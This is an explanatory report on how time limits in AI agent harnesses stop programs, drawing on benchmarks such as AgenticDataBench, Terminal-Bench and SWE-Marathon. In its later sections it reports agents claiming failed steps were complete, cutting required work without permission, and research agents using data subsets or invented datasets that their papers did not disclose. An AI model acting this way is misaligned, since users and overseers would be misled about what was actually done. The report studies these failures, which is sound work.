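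When a time limit stops a program, the model sees the partial output only if the harness keeps it and passes it on. In UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, the function that runs a subprocess returns an object containing the printed output if the program finishes, but raises an error instead if the program exceeds its timeout. A developer who wants to show the model the partial output has to arrange for that separately.

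Files are safer, but the last one written may be incomplete. A program stopped while writing a table of 50,000 rows can leave a readable file with 31,000 rows and no sign that any are missing.

Losing variables also means losing loaded data. Suppose that reading the records takes 10 seconds, the NumPy pair search takes 25 seconds, and each run has a limit of 30 seconds. If variables persist between runs, the agent can read the records in one run and search them in the next. If every run starts afresh, the agent must do both in one run, which takes 35 seconds and always exceeds the limit.

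The SageMath agent worked under the stricter arrangement, in which every run used a new interpreter and variables disappeared even after a successful run. Across the 15 systems that Snopov and Magai tested, 664 of the 2,547 exceptions were `NameError`s, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. Usually the code had relied on variables from an earlier run. Some models coped with a fresh interpreter much better than others: DeepSeek 3.2 made 151 of these errors, while Claude Opus 4.7 made none.

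*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents control a simulated robot. Variables and functions persist from one program to the next, but a timeout interrupts the running program and clears them. The harness reports the interruption to the agent, which may otherwise write code that relies on measurements no longer in memory.

The reset can discard the program's memory, but it does not put the robot or the objects back where they were. If a program picks up a cup before it times out, rerunning it from the first line may make the robot reach for a cup it is already holding. The reset also cannot undo an agent's other outside actions, such as sending an email or updating a database.

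Keeping the old variables can also be risky. After a timeout, a Monty session still accepts new code, but the timeout may have interrupted an operation and left damaged values in memory. Pydantic tells developers to discard the session, which Monty does not do automatically. A harness that keeps using the session might return a wrong result without reporting an error.

When an Inspect attempt reaches a limit on the whole task, the framework scores whatever exists at that point, and UK AISI notes that the result is nearly always "incorrect". An attempt can still succeed if the completed work survives. In CodeActionBench, the scoring program examines the simulated scene after the attempt ends. It counted four attempts as successes because Claude Opus 5 had completed the task, even though each attempt reached a task limit before the agent reported success.

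### Current per-run limits

| System | Limit on one run | What carries over between ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| smolagents, local executor | 30 seconds by default | Variables |
| Anthropic's bash tool, sample code | 30 seconds | The shell session |
| SageMath agent of Snopov and Magai | 45 seconds wall-clock, 50 seconds CPU | No variables |
| SciLaws-Bench | 100 seconds wall-clock | At least the data supplied by the harness |
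| Google Cloud's code execution service | 300 seconds | State within the same sandbox |

SciLaws-Bench is the benchmark in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Its harness loads the observations into the sandbox, so an agent doesn't have to use part of a second attempt to read them from a file. Calls to the model have a separate limit of 120 seconds, with one retry, because a time limit on Python code doesn't end a call when the model fails to reply.

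Google Cloud's *Code Execution troubleshooting* advises developers whose code times out to make it faster or break it into smaller steps. Smaller steps are practical there because an agent can keep using the same sandbox, which retains its state until it expires. Splitting work is harder for the SageMath agent because it has to print any intermediate result and copy it into its next program, and the host rejects outputs larger than 262,144 bytes.

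In Codex, the limit can vary from one command to the next, because the model may set it.

The NumPy pair search takes about 25 seconds, so it finishes within every limit in the table if its data is already loaded. The plain Python version takes about 21 minutes, which is longer than any of the limits.

### Idle and busy machines

The NumPy search takes about 25 seconds with a full core, which leaves five seconds under a 30-second limit. If another program takes half of the core, the search needs about 50 seconds and the harness stops it, although the code and the data are the same. The search needs at least 25/30 of the core, or about 83 per cent, to finish in time.

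Programs can easily run short of processor time when a developer runs many agents at once. If 16 single-core programs share eight cores, each gets about half a core. A benchmark run this way may record more timeouts than one that tests the agents one by one, and the error message the model receives will not show that the machine was busy.

A CPU limit is much less sensitive to this, since a program uses no CPU time while it waits for a core. The search still needs about 25 seconds of CPU time on the busy machine. The figure varies slightly, because programs on neighbouring cores compete for memory and a slower processor takes longer to do the same work.

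Monty offers a CPU clock for this reason, though only on Linux. Pydantic requires developers who choose it to set a wall-clock deadline too, because a blocked program uses no CPU time and would never reach the CPU limit. The deadline needs to be considerably longer than the CPU limit, because on a very busy machine it can still stop a program that has CPU time left.

Inspect's working time excludes the time a command spends queueing for a free slot, but includes all the time the command spends running, even if the machine is running at half speed.

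CodeActionBench avoids most of these delays by using a simulated clock. Each task limits the robot's movements to five times the length of a demonstration in simulated seconds, with a minimum of 60. The model's thinking time and delays at its provider do not count. The best configuration that Lyu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra with Codex, took a median of 477 seconds of wall-clock time per attempt but only 33 simulated seconds. A busy machine might double the wall-clock time without adding any simulated time.

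## How often do limits stop work that would have succeeded?

To measure false stops, researchers have to rerun the stopped work with a higher limit and count how often it succeeds. Most benchmarks report only how often agents run out of time, which is an upper bound on how often false stops occur. For example, if a limit stops 10 per cent of attempts and three in ten of those would have succeeded, false stops are 3 per cent of all attempts.

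Two studies from 2026 gave agents more time, with conflicting results. One raised the limits on up to ten failed data-analysis tasks and found no significant gain. The other gave agents up to 32 times as long to finish whole tasks, and this removed most of a 20-point difference between two harnesses.

A rerun is easiest to interpret when the limit applies to a single run. The harness can save the stopped program and run it again without a limit. If the data and random numbers are the same, a correct result shows that the program would have succeeded had it not been stopped.

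When a limit stops a whole task, there is no fixed program to rerun under a higher limit. The agent has to start again, and it may succeed the second time by luck. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran the same small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run, 35 in only some runs, and 83 in none. A fair test of a higher limit therefore needs a control group of failed attempts that start again under the old limit.

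Researchers can also give every attempt a very high limit from the start and record when it finishes. The old limit would have cut off any attempt that succeeds after the old deadline. This works best if the agents aren't told their limit, because an agent told it has two hours may plan differently from one told it has ten.

### Limits on single runs

The main evidence on per-run limits comes from *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 344 data-analysis tasks from 15 fields, including finance, healthcare and transport. The tasks average 493 megabytes of data each. Six similar earlier benchmarks averaged between 0.8 and 54 megabytes, so slow programs should matter more in this benchmark.

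The study paired each of four harnesses with each of three models: Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harnesses had different limits:

| Harness | Limit on one run | Limit on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| DA-Agent, built for data science | 1 minute | 80 steps |
| smolagents | 5 minutes | 40 steps |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | adaptive | 60 minutes |
| Codex | adaptive | 60 minutes |

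In this study, smolagents sent its code to a remote Jupyter kernel, a separate process that keeps variables between runs. The team chose the five-minute limit to cope with unstable connections to that kernel. The results therefore do not apply to the local smolagents executor's cap of ten million operations or its default 30-second limit.

The one-minute limit in DA-Agent cannot have stopped runs very often. Depending on the model, 92 to 96 per cent of DA-Agent's steps succeeded. If timeouts count as unsuccessful steps, they made up at most 4 to 8 per cent of steps, and the true figure is lower because ordinary errors also count as unsuccessful. With 14 to 20 steps per attempt, that is at most about one timeout per attempt on average.

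Marketing tasks had the largest share of failures caused by per-run and per-task limits. Each of these tasks comes with about 3.3 gigabytes of data, often in single files of a gigabyte or more. Most harnesses tended to write a new program at each step and load the same file again, so a large part of each run was spent rereading data. The smolagents setup loaded a file once and kept it in memory. Averaged over the three models, it scored 43 per cent on the marketing tasks, while the other harnesses scored between 27 and 38 per cent.

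The harnesses differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show how many marketing tasks failed because of the limits. But it suggests that many of the stopped programs were inefficient rather than stuck in infinite loops. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, sometimes avoided the problem by reading only the columns it needed.

DA-Agent's poor results in training and applying statistical models also suggest false stops. The results were poor with all three language models, and Sun, Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the one-minute limit, which can stop training on a table with many columns and push the agent towards a simpler model. Such training normally finishes if it has enough time.

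The team then sampled up to ten tasks that had failed because of a per-run timeout or a task limit, and reran them with the relevant limit raised. Neither change significantly improved the scores. Raising the task limits mostly prolonged unproductive loops, and raising the per-run timeout sometimes led agents into less effective lines of reasoning. Less than 0.6 per cent of all tasks had failed because of the task limits.

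Ten tasks are too few to show that false stops are rare. Suppose that five of the ten succeeded when they had more time and the other five still failed. Half the stops would have been false, but the gain would not be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A sign test, which measures how likely chance alone is to produce five changes in the same direction, gives a p-value of 0.06. Even if none of the ten had succeeded, the true share of false stops could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that share a sample of ten would contain no false stops about one time in twenty. The paper describes the outcome of the rerun without giving scores, so it is unclear which case is closer to what happened.

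The rerun also measured false stops only indirectly, because it compared the scores of whole tasks, whereas a per-run limit stops individual programs. A stopped program might have been correct and finished a minute later, and the agent might still have failed the task because of a mistake elsewhere. This is quite likely in AgenticDataBench, where the best pairing of model and harness scored only 49 per cent overall and errors in the analysis itself caused more failures than anything else. An agent can also lose a correct program to a timeout, write a faster one and pass, in which case the false stop would not appear among the failures.

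The rerun is reasonable evidence that allowing more time per run does not easily raise scores on these tasks. It does not show how many of the stopped programs were correct.

### Limits on whole tasks

Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, such as building old software or cracking the password of an archive. Each task has its own wall-clock limit. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues repaired faulty tasks to produce version 2.1 and tested 19 pairings of model and harness.

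At the standard limits, more than half of the failed trials ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18 per cent with Gemini CLI, Google's harness, to 68 per cent with Claude Code. Because each harness ran a different set of models, these figures don't show which harness is slowest. The analysis excludes trials that ended because of infrastructure faults, about 27 per cent of the total.

The tests grade whatever the agent has left behind, so a timed-out trial can still pass, and 11.8 per cent of them did. In those trials the agent had already done the work and was still checking or changing it, so the timeout did no harm.

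To find out how many of the other timeouts had stopped work that would have succeeded, the team raised the limits for some of the agents to as much as 32 times the original, which turns 15 minutes into eight hours. Agents could still stop as soon as they had finished. They solved more tasks with more time, up to a point. At the highest setting, few runs timed out except those with the small Qwen 3.5 models, so the rest of the agents failed most of their unsolved tasks for reasons other than the time limit. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, solved most of the tasks it could fairly quickly. Smaller models kept improving for longer but levelled off with fewer tasks solved.

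The clearest sign of false stops comes from comparing two harnesses running the same model. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, a simpler open-source harness. With time limits 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. (The abstract describes the gap as closed, but the results section describes it as mostly closed.) For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

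These figures imply a high rate of false stops. If the Codex score did not fall when the limit rose, GPT-5.4 mini must have gained at least 25 points with Terminus-2, so in about one of every four attempts the standard limit stopped work that would have succeeded. Luck on a second try is unlikely to explain the gain, since it would have helped both harnesses. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Terminal-Bench does not give agents their time limit, so they did not plan around the longer one either.

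But this evidence that agents are slow doesn't necessarily mean their programs are, because the limit covers everything the agent does, including the time the model takes to produce text. Both harnesses ran the GPT-5.4 models at a very high reasoning setting, which makes a model write a lot before it acts. An agent could run out of time even if each of its programs finished in a second, and a higher limit on each program run would not help it.

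Longer limits produce far fewer timeouts. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks such as preparing financial workbooks and animating 3D models, and gave each attempt five hours. Only 3.8 per cent of attempts reached that limit. Those attempts scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the attempts that ended earlier.

It is tempting to conclude that the cap cost those attempts 12.5 points each. But the attempts that reach a five-hour cap are not a random sample. Harder tasks take longer, and an agent that is lost may keep going until something stops it. Both would produce low scores among the stopped attempts even if the cap did no harm. The results by level of difficulty show part of this effect:

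| Level | Average score below the cap | Average score at the cap | Difference | Share of attempts that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 48.6 | 39.2 | 9.4 | 3.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 25.9 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 7.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 6.4% |

Attempts on the hardest tasks reached the cap about twice as often as attempts on other tasks. Within each difficulty level, the difference in scores is 6 to 9 points, smaller than the overall 12.5. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects variation in difficulty within a level, and some may be harm caused by the cap, but only a rerun could separate the two.

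The cap had little effect on the benchmark's average score. The average would have risen by about half a point if the stopped attempts had scored as well as the others, and by about three points if they had all scored a perfect 100.

Nguyen reports an experiment in which AI agents did most of the work under a human owner. It tested a small model on 231 coding tasks, four times each, with several versions of the prompts. One version slowed the agent from an average of 78 seconds per attempt to 137. As a result, the number of attempts that ended unsolved at the five-minute limit rose from 17 to 106 out of 924.

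Most of those 89 extra timeouts probably did not cut off attempts that were about to succeed. The success rate dropped by only 2.1 points, or about 19 attempts, which is small enough to be chance. If the drop is real and the new prompts did not change the quality of the agent's work, about one in five of the extra timeouts stopped an attempt that would have succeeded. The margin of error allows anything from none to about half.

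### Correct programs and automatic grading

The software that grades code has time limits too. A program that gives the right answer on every test can still fail because one test takes too long. Sometimes this is intended. One task in SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of large software projects, is to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader first checks 20 cases for correctness and then requires a running time of at most 10,400 microseconds. A correct program that takes 11,000 microseconds fails because speed is part of the task. If speed isn't part of the task and the limit is there only to catch endless loops, failing a correct program for taking too long is a false stop.

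Running the task writer's reference solution is a simple way to check these limits. The solution is known to be correct, so if it runs out of time or memory, the limit is too low.

Buchanan and colleagues made this check when they repaired Terminal-Bench. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of those had environment problems, such as limits that were too tight. In some tasks, the reference solution, the tests or the agents had reached the memory or disk limit. The team gave four of the 28 tasks more time.

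It is hard to say how many successes the old time limits prevented. On a task that involved cracking an archive's password, the team changed only the time and memory, and agents' pass rate rose from 75.0 to 86.7 per cent. But on another task, where the team changed only the reference solution, the pass rate fell from 75.0 to 68.3 per cent, so a shift of several points can happen by chance. The pass rate on an image-recognition task rose far more, from 5.0 to 69.2 per cent, but that task also received new instructions, new tests, more memory and more processor cores, so the extra time may have had little to do with the improvement.

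Running a task's reference solution under the time limit reveals only limits that are too short for that solution. The solution's author usually knows the problem well and may have written an efficient program. If the reference solution takes 20 seconds and the limit is 60, the task passes this check, but an agent's correct program that takes 90 seconds still fails.

### Nearly finished or going nowhere

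The studies disagree partly because timeouts stop some agents that were making steady progress and others that would have failed however long they had.

In Harbor-Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, 453 of 1,476 attempts (31 per cent) ran out of time without giving an answer, about eight times the rate in Agents' Last Exam. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that, while building the collection, they found four tasks that no agent could have finished. The tests were waiting for events that the simulated environment never sent, so every attempt timed out, and a higher limit would not have helped.

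Agents can also get stuck by themselves. In SWE-Marathon, where the limits range from two to ten hours, Desai and colleagues found an agent that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With three of the five harnesses they examined most closely, attempts with longer streaks of identical calls succeeded less often. More time is unlikely to help such an agent, which is consistent with the unproductive loops in the AgenticDataBench rerun.

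Other SWE-Marathon agents had a partly working program and were still dealing with the remaining cases when they timed out. Timeouts, which included both kinds of run, made up 165 of the 526 failures analysed, or 31 per cent.

Agents differ in speed, so a fixed limit is stricter for some than for others, as the Terminal-Bench comparison also showed. In Harbor-Index, the three strongest models timed out in 18.7 per cent of their attempts, and the six weaker ones in 36.7 per cent. Timeouts also depended on the harness. On the same tasks, models timed out in 42 per cent of attempts with Terminus-2, but in 26 per cent with each model's other harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). Some tasks take longer with Terminus-2 because it lacks built-in tools for images and web pages.

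A faster agent does not necessarily solve more tasks. In Nguyen's experiments, the time limit ended 12.6 per cent of the attempts by a larger model and only 0.3 per cent of those by a smaller one, which produces text almost three times as fast. But the smaller model solved far fewer tasks when both tried the same ones. It usually failed by submitting a wrong fix after about a minute and a half, and giving it more time "would change almost nothing".

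Whether a stop counts as false also depends on how much more time the agent could have had. One SWE-Marathon agent spent its full three hours writing a tool that analyses Java code. The task required every test to pass, but when the limit stopped the agent, the tool passed 42.8 per cent of the main tests and several of its functions were almost entirely missing. Another ten minutes would not have been enough to finish, but another ten hours might have been, so the same stop could count as correct under a slightly higher limit and false under a much higher one. A rate of false stops therefore means little unless the study also gives the limit it used for the rerun.

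## What do agents do after their code is stopped?

When a per-run limit stops an agent's code, the agent's next attempt depends on what it learned from the stop, which is usually very little. An agent can respond to a per-task limit only before reaching it, by choosing work that takes less time.

### What the agent learns

Anthropic's sample code for its bash tool returns only the line "Command timed out after 30 seconds" to the model and discards any output the command had printed. According to Gumloop's *My Python Script Timed Out*, agents on that automation platform receive a similar line after Python code has run for 300 seconds, sometimes with partial output, and typically try a different approach. The line gives only the time limit, so it doesn't show whether the program was about to finish or would never have finished.

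The agent does have the source code. If it rereads the broken counter loop, it will probably notice the missing `i = i + 1`. If it rereads the pair search and knows that the file has 50,000 records, it can estimate that the program needs far more than 30 seconds. The cause is much harder to find when the program spends its time downloading a file, running a library call or waiting for a busy processor, because the code does not show how long those take.

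Language models also have no internal clock. They observe tokens rather than elapsed time (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026). *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. Removing time information from the record multiplied the typical error by five for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 2.5 for GPT-6 Astra, mostly on short questions.

The message an agent receives after a stop is sometimes misleading. ConnectOnion's *Ten minutes was not a timeout policy* (2026) describes an agent that requested two hours for a shell command. The software silently reduced this to ten minutes and reported the stop as ordinary text, so the agent treated the command as completed. A reply in *Agents being stopped and falsely attributed to me*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, explains that commands running longer than about ten minutes end with a "user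 aborted" error. A model may interpret this error to mean that the user did not want the command run.

The command may also still be running, as with an abandoned thread. In one test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and finished. If the agent had repeated it, the work would have happened twice. This matters much more for a payment or a database update than for a calculation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives the same warning about operations with side effects. The agent should check what happened before trying again.

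### How the wording affects the next attempt

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how the wording of an error message affects recovery. They gave five OpenAI models tasks that required tool calls, made one call fail, and continued from the same saved state with different error texts. When the failure was a rate limit (too many requests to the service), the models recovered in 6 per cent of trials after reading "Wait before retrying." and in 88 per cent after being told to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again. Repeating the call would have worked at once in every trial. The models recovered in 59 per cent of trials after a bare "Operation failed." but in only 5 per cent after an accurate statement of the cause, probably because a model that reads about a rate limit takes it as a reason to stop.

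The experiment included no execution timeouts. When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument, the wording of the error message changed recovery by at most four points. A timeout can be caused by the agent's code or by something outside it. If the program is slow, the agent can find the cause in its own code, so the wording may matter little. If the machine was busy, the agent can learn this only from the message or by investigating.

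Woo and colleagues sort errors by whether the agent should repeat the call, change it, or stop and tell the user. They tested a short note that restates the failed call and recommends one of these responses. On one benchmark, the note raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On another benchmark, it brought no measurable gain.

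Such advice is hard to give after a timeout because any of the three responses may be right. The agent should rerun the code if the machine was busy, change it if the algorithm was slow, and report to the user if the job is too large for the limit. A harness that has measured only the time cannot distinguish these cases.

Google Cloud advises optimising the code or splitting it into smaller steps. Both suit a slow program and keep all the data. But the advice is in developer documentation, so an agent may never see it unless the developer adds it to the prompt or the error message.

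### Running the same code again

An agent that runs the same program again is still trying to answer the original question, and rerunning makes sense if the cause was temporary. For example, a 30-second limit might stop the NumPy pair search while the machine is busy, but the same search might finish a minute later. Rerunning the plain Python version from the start will never work under that limit.

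*ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of a tool-using agent, lists execution timeouts among the errors where retrying uses up the budget without giving the model new evidence. It adds that repeated timeouts can lead an agent to write its final answer under time pressure, with too little checking.

Agents sometimes retry unchanged code. In a Cursor forum post, *Cursor must not decide when to time-out and stop terminal commands*, a user describes an agent that interrupts a long test run, says the command seems to have been interrupted, and runs it again.

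In a more extreme case from *CLI-Universe* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model had to compile CompCert, a C compiler, in an environment that stopped every command after at most 120 seconds. The agent kept requesting more time, eventually 72,000 seconds (20 hours), but the limit stayed at 120 seconds. On turn 12, even a command that only prints "hello" timed out, a strong sign that the compilation was not the problem. The agent continued to turn 159, and none of its 163 commands succeeded.

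A detector of repeated calls could miss this pattern. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* reminds the agent after five identical calls and ends the attempt after eight identical failures. It treats calls as identical only if their arguments match exactly, so if the requested time is one of the arguments, changing it restarts the count.

### Doing the same work faster

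An agent can also answer the original question with a faster program that computes the same result. Often it only has to avoid unnecessary work. In AgenticDataBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this by reading only the columns it needed. Sun and colleagues mention Parquet files, which store each column separately, so a program can skip the rest. If a table has 40 columns of similar size and the question concerns two, the program reads about a twentieth of the data. It still reads every row, so totals and averages do not change.

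*CLIMATEAGENT* (2025) reports that valid programs for analysing climate data exceeded a 120-second limit because they downloaded a lot of data, looped slowly over files, or processed values one at a time instead of as whole arrays. An agent can often fix the last two problems by rewriting the code, but a large download may take just as long in the new version unless the agent can request less data or save what has already arrived.

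Some slow programs need a better algorithm. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, gives the example of counting the triples of whole numbers (a, b, c) from 1 to N for which a + b, b + c and c + a are all multiples of K. A model wrote a program that checks all N³ triples. But the conditions hold exactly when a, b and c all leave remainder 0 when divided by K or, if K is even, all leave remainder K/2. For N = 1,000 and K = 10, the slow program checks a billion triples. The fast method counts the 100 numbers that leave remainder 0 and the 100 that leave remainder 5, then cubes each count and adds the results to get 100³ + 100³ = 2,000,000.

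Models do not always find such a shortcut after a timeout. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, returned failed programs to a model along with the type of error. The model struggled to fix programs that had exceeded the time limit, because this required a more efficient algorithm. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) describes one problem for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten versions of a program. Each version passed at least 99.56 per cent of the test cases but ran out of time.

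These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much better at programming. Contest organisers also often set time limits to rule out simple methods. An agent speeding up an ordinary data analysis may need only a standard library function.

If the timeout has cleared the agent's variables, the rewritten code must also repeat earlier steps. *SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent system for spatial reasoning, reloads the original inputs and tools, but the agent has to recompute any intermediate results.

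### Using a cheaper method or less data

An agent can also switch to a method that needs less computation but gives a different result. Sun and colleagues report that DA-Agent's one-minute limit pushed agents towards simpler statistical models.

A simpler model can still make a prediction for every customer in the table, so the output looks complete, but the predictions may be less accurate. If the user wants to know which customers are likely to buy, any reasonable model answers the question. But if the user asked for a particular kind of model, replacing it changes the task, and the agent should say so.

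The evidence that the limit caused agents to use simpler models is only suggestive, partly because another LLM scored the agents' individual skills. Agents also simplify their work when nothing has stopped them. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Claude Code trained its image-analysis networks for fewer passes over the data when it had to complete the whole analysis than when it had to do only that stage.

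Agents can also save time by using less data. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes an agent with ten hours to find good training data for a language model. The amount of data rose to 264,000 rows by the fourth round, then fell in every later round, ending at 69,000. The agent was responding to a per-task limit that had not yet taken effect, and the smaller sets left time for more attempts. Using fewer rows was reasonable because the goal was a good model. But if the user asks about the rows themselves, such as their total or their closest pair, leaving some out answers a different question.

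### Giving up

An agent that gives up and says so leaves the question unanswered, but it does not mislead the user. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one agent said it was giving up because the system was "consistently unresponsive to tool calls". It then got stuck repeating that message.

A worse outcome is that the agent leaves the work unfinished and reports success. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examined a sample of 2,157 final reports by coding agents. In 52 per cent of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. Few failures in the study came from running out of time, so this figure does not measure what agents do after a timeout. It does suggest that users should not rely on the final report to learn that an agent has abandoned part of a task.

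The SpatialClaw harness always returns a best-effort answer once execution has started, even if the agent's code never reached the command that submits one. The user may mistake this for a finished result unless the harness labels it as best-effort.

### The closest pair after a timeout

Suppose a 30-second limit has stopped the plain Python search for the closest pair among 50,000 records. At a million comparisons per second, the agent's options are:

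| Next attempt | Result | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same program again | Stops after 2.4 per cent of the pairs | None |
| Save progress and continue in further runs | Finishes after at least 42 runs | The original one |
| Compare whole arrays with NumPy | Finishes in about 25 seconds | The original one |
| Build a spatial index | Usually finishes within a second if the records have few columns | The original one |
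| Sort by one column and compare only neighbours in that order | Finishes within a second | Which of these neighbours are closest |
| Search only 7,746 records | Finishes in about 30 seconds | Which of those records are closest |
| Give up | No answer | None |

A spatial index arranges records by position so that a search can skip those that are too far away. One common type, the k-d tree, repeatedly splits the records into two groups according to one of their columns. When it looks for a record's nearest neighbour, it can ignore a whole group if even the closest possible point in that group is farther away than the best match so far. SciPy, a scientific library for Python, includes a compiled version:

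```python
from scipy.spatial import cKDTree

distances, neighbours = cKDTree(X).query(X, k=2)
i = distances[:, 1].argmin()
pair = neighbours[i]
j = pair[pair != i][0]
```

The program retrieves two neighbours for each record because the nearest match is normally the record itself, at distance zero. It then picks the record whose second match is closest. The last two lines ensure that `j` is a different record from `i`, even if the file contains duplicates.

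The tree search covers every record and gives the exact answer, apart from rounding. It works best when each record has only a few numerical columns. With dozens of columns, the tree can rule out few groups, and the search may be no faster than comparing every pair. It also needs a distance that the library supports, such as ordinary straight-line distance. An agent comparing chemical compounds with a custom similarity score may need another kind of index. The sandbox must allow SciPy.

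Sorting by one column is just as quick and uses every record, but it can miss the closest pair. Two customers with nearly the same age and income may be far apart in a list sorted by age because hundreds of others have ages in between.

### When agents stop their own programs

Agents can also make false stops themselves by killing a program they think is taking too long. The neuroscience case study covered 96 trials in which agents analysed videos of fruit flies. In four instances, an agent mistook CPU time for wall-clock time, overestimated how long a training run had taken by a factor of 13 to 42, and killed the run.

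In one of these cases, Claude Opus 4.6 listed the running processes 11 minutes after it had started to train a neural network. The list showed 458 minutes of CPU time. The agent concluded that the training had been running for 7.6 hours, killed it and started again. The CPU time was high because the program was using many cores at once. The same line of the list showed average use of 4,273 per cent of a core, or almost 43 cores. Dividing 458 minutes by 42.73 gives 10.7 minutes, close to the true running time.

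The agent's reason for stopping was wrong, but the training run might still have produced a poor model, so this may not have been a false stop in the strict sense.

Agents in the study were also inconsistent about how long to let training continue. In one trial, GPT-5.4 stopped a network after three passes over the data because its error had levelled off at about 6.6 pixels. It then tried a different design, which had a larger error of about 7.6 pixels after the first pass. This time the agent let training continue, and by the third pass the error had fallen to about 5.0 pixels. The first network might also have improved with more training.

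An agent may stop a program early even when a counter shows its progress. In *Compiling for testing gets aborted, please make that smarter*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, a user shows Codex interrupting a compilation at step 829 of 938 because it was "taking too long".

Newer agents may be better at managing time, but they vary widely. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra in Codex typically missed the target by a factor of 1.2, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code by a factor of 2.9. Both agents could check a clock, and working for a requested time is a different skill from judging whether a slow program is worth waiting for.

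Agents can also fail to stop a program when they want to. In the neuroscience trial where the terminal was stuck for 82 minutes, it recovered only at step 132, more than 100 steps after the agent first tried to cancel its script and write a more efficient one. Terminals became temporarily unresponsive in 5 of the 42 trials with that harness, and the agents used many tokens on repeated messages about being stuck.

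## When does a retry on part of the data give a wrong answer?

A retry on part of the data can give a wrong answer when the answer depends on a few particular records. For example, a search for the closest pair of records returns the wrong pair if the sample leaves out either of the two. A random sample usually gives a good estimate of an average, because an average depends a little on every record.

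### Documented cases

There is little direct evidence that agents cut their data after a timeout. In one *CLIMATEAGENT* task, a program timed out after 120 seconds and eventually succeeded after retries, but the log has no record of a smaller dataset. Sun and colleagues report a switch to simpler statistical models, which changes the method rather than the data. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology, has one failure label for analysing fewer samples than the task specified and another for stopping before writing all outputs, for example because the agent ran out of turns or time. Neither label shows whether an agent dropped samples because a run was stopped.

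Benchmark scores can also hide the cause of a wrong answer. In the data-science benchmark *DA-Code*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024) stopped any action by their DA-Agent after 300 seconds and told the agent about the timeout. Their grader gave a table full marks if the required columns matched the reference exactly, and zero otherwise. A table computed from 90 per cent of the rows would usually score zero, the same as an empty table, so researchers have to read the agents' code to find retries on part of the data.

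In the clearest cases of undisclosed subsets, agents used only part of the data to save time, and no timeout was recorded. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The task was to classify sequences of coloured shapes, but the researchers had secretly made some of the labels wrong. With 30 per cent of the test labels wrong, even a perfect classifier should score about 70 per cent.

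One run by a system called Agent Laboratory reported 71 per cent, but its code had used only part of the benchmark. A small test set could easily explain the extra point, because on 500 examples a score that averages 70 per cent varies by about two points by chance. In another run, the system made up a dataset. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping, but the change appears in neither run's paper. The second system, The AI Scientist v2, used subsets or invented data in five runs, although its instructions included scripts for loading the full data. Its papers did not always include the fact that the data had been changed.

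Those systems date from 2025, but newer agents also cut their work without being forced to. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to carry out research projects proposed by scientists, with no time limit on the task. In 21 of the 64 attempts whose records they inspected, the agent had, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal. So even a transcript of an agent timing out and then using less data would not prove that the timeout was the cause. Researchers would need to run the same task with a higher limit and see whether the agent still cut the data.

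### What a random sample can answer

Suppose a file holds 50,000 orders, five from each of 10,000 customers. The average order is $60, with a standard deviation of $40, and 1,000 orders arrived late. After a timeout, the agent draws 1,414 orders at random. This is the largest sample in which a search can compare every pair within ten million operations, or one million comparisons at ten operations each.

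| Question | Full file | Typical result from 1,414 random orders |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average order? | $60 | $60, give or take $1 |
| What is the total? | $3,000,000 | $85,000 before scaling up |
| How many orders were late? | 1,000 | 28 before scaling up |
| How many customers are there? | 10,000 | 1,336 |
| Which order is the largest? | The largest | About the 35th largest |
| Which two orders are most alike? | The closest pair | Almost always a different pair |

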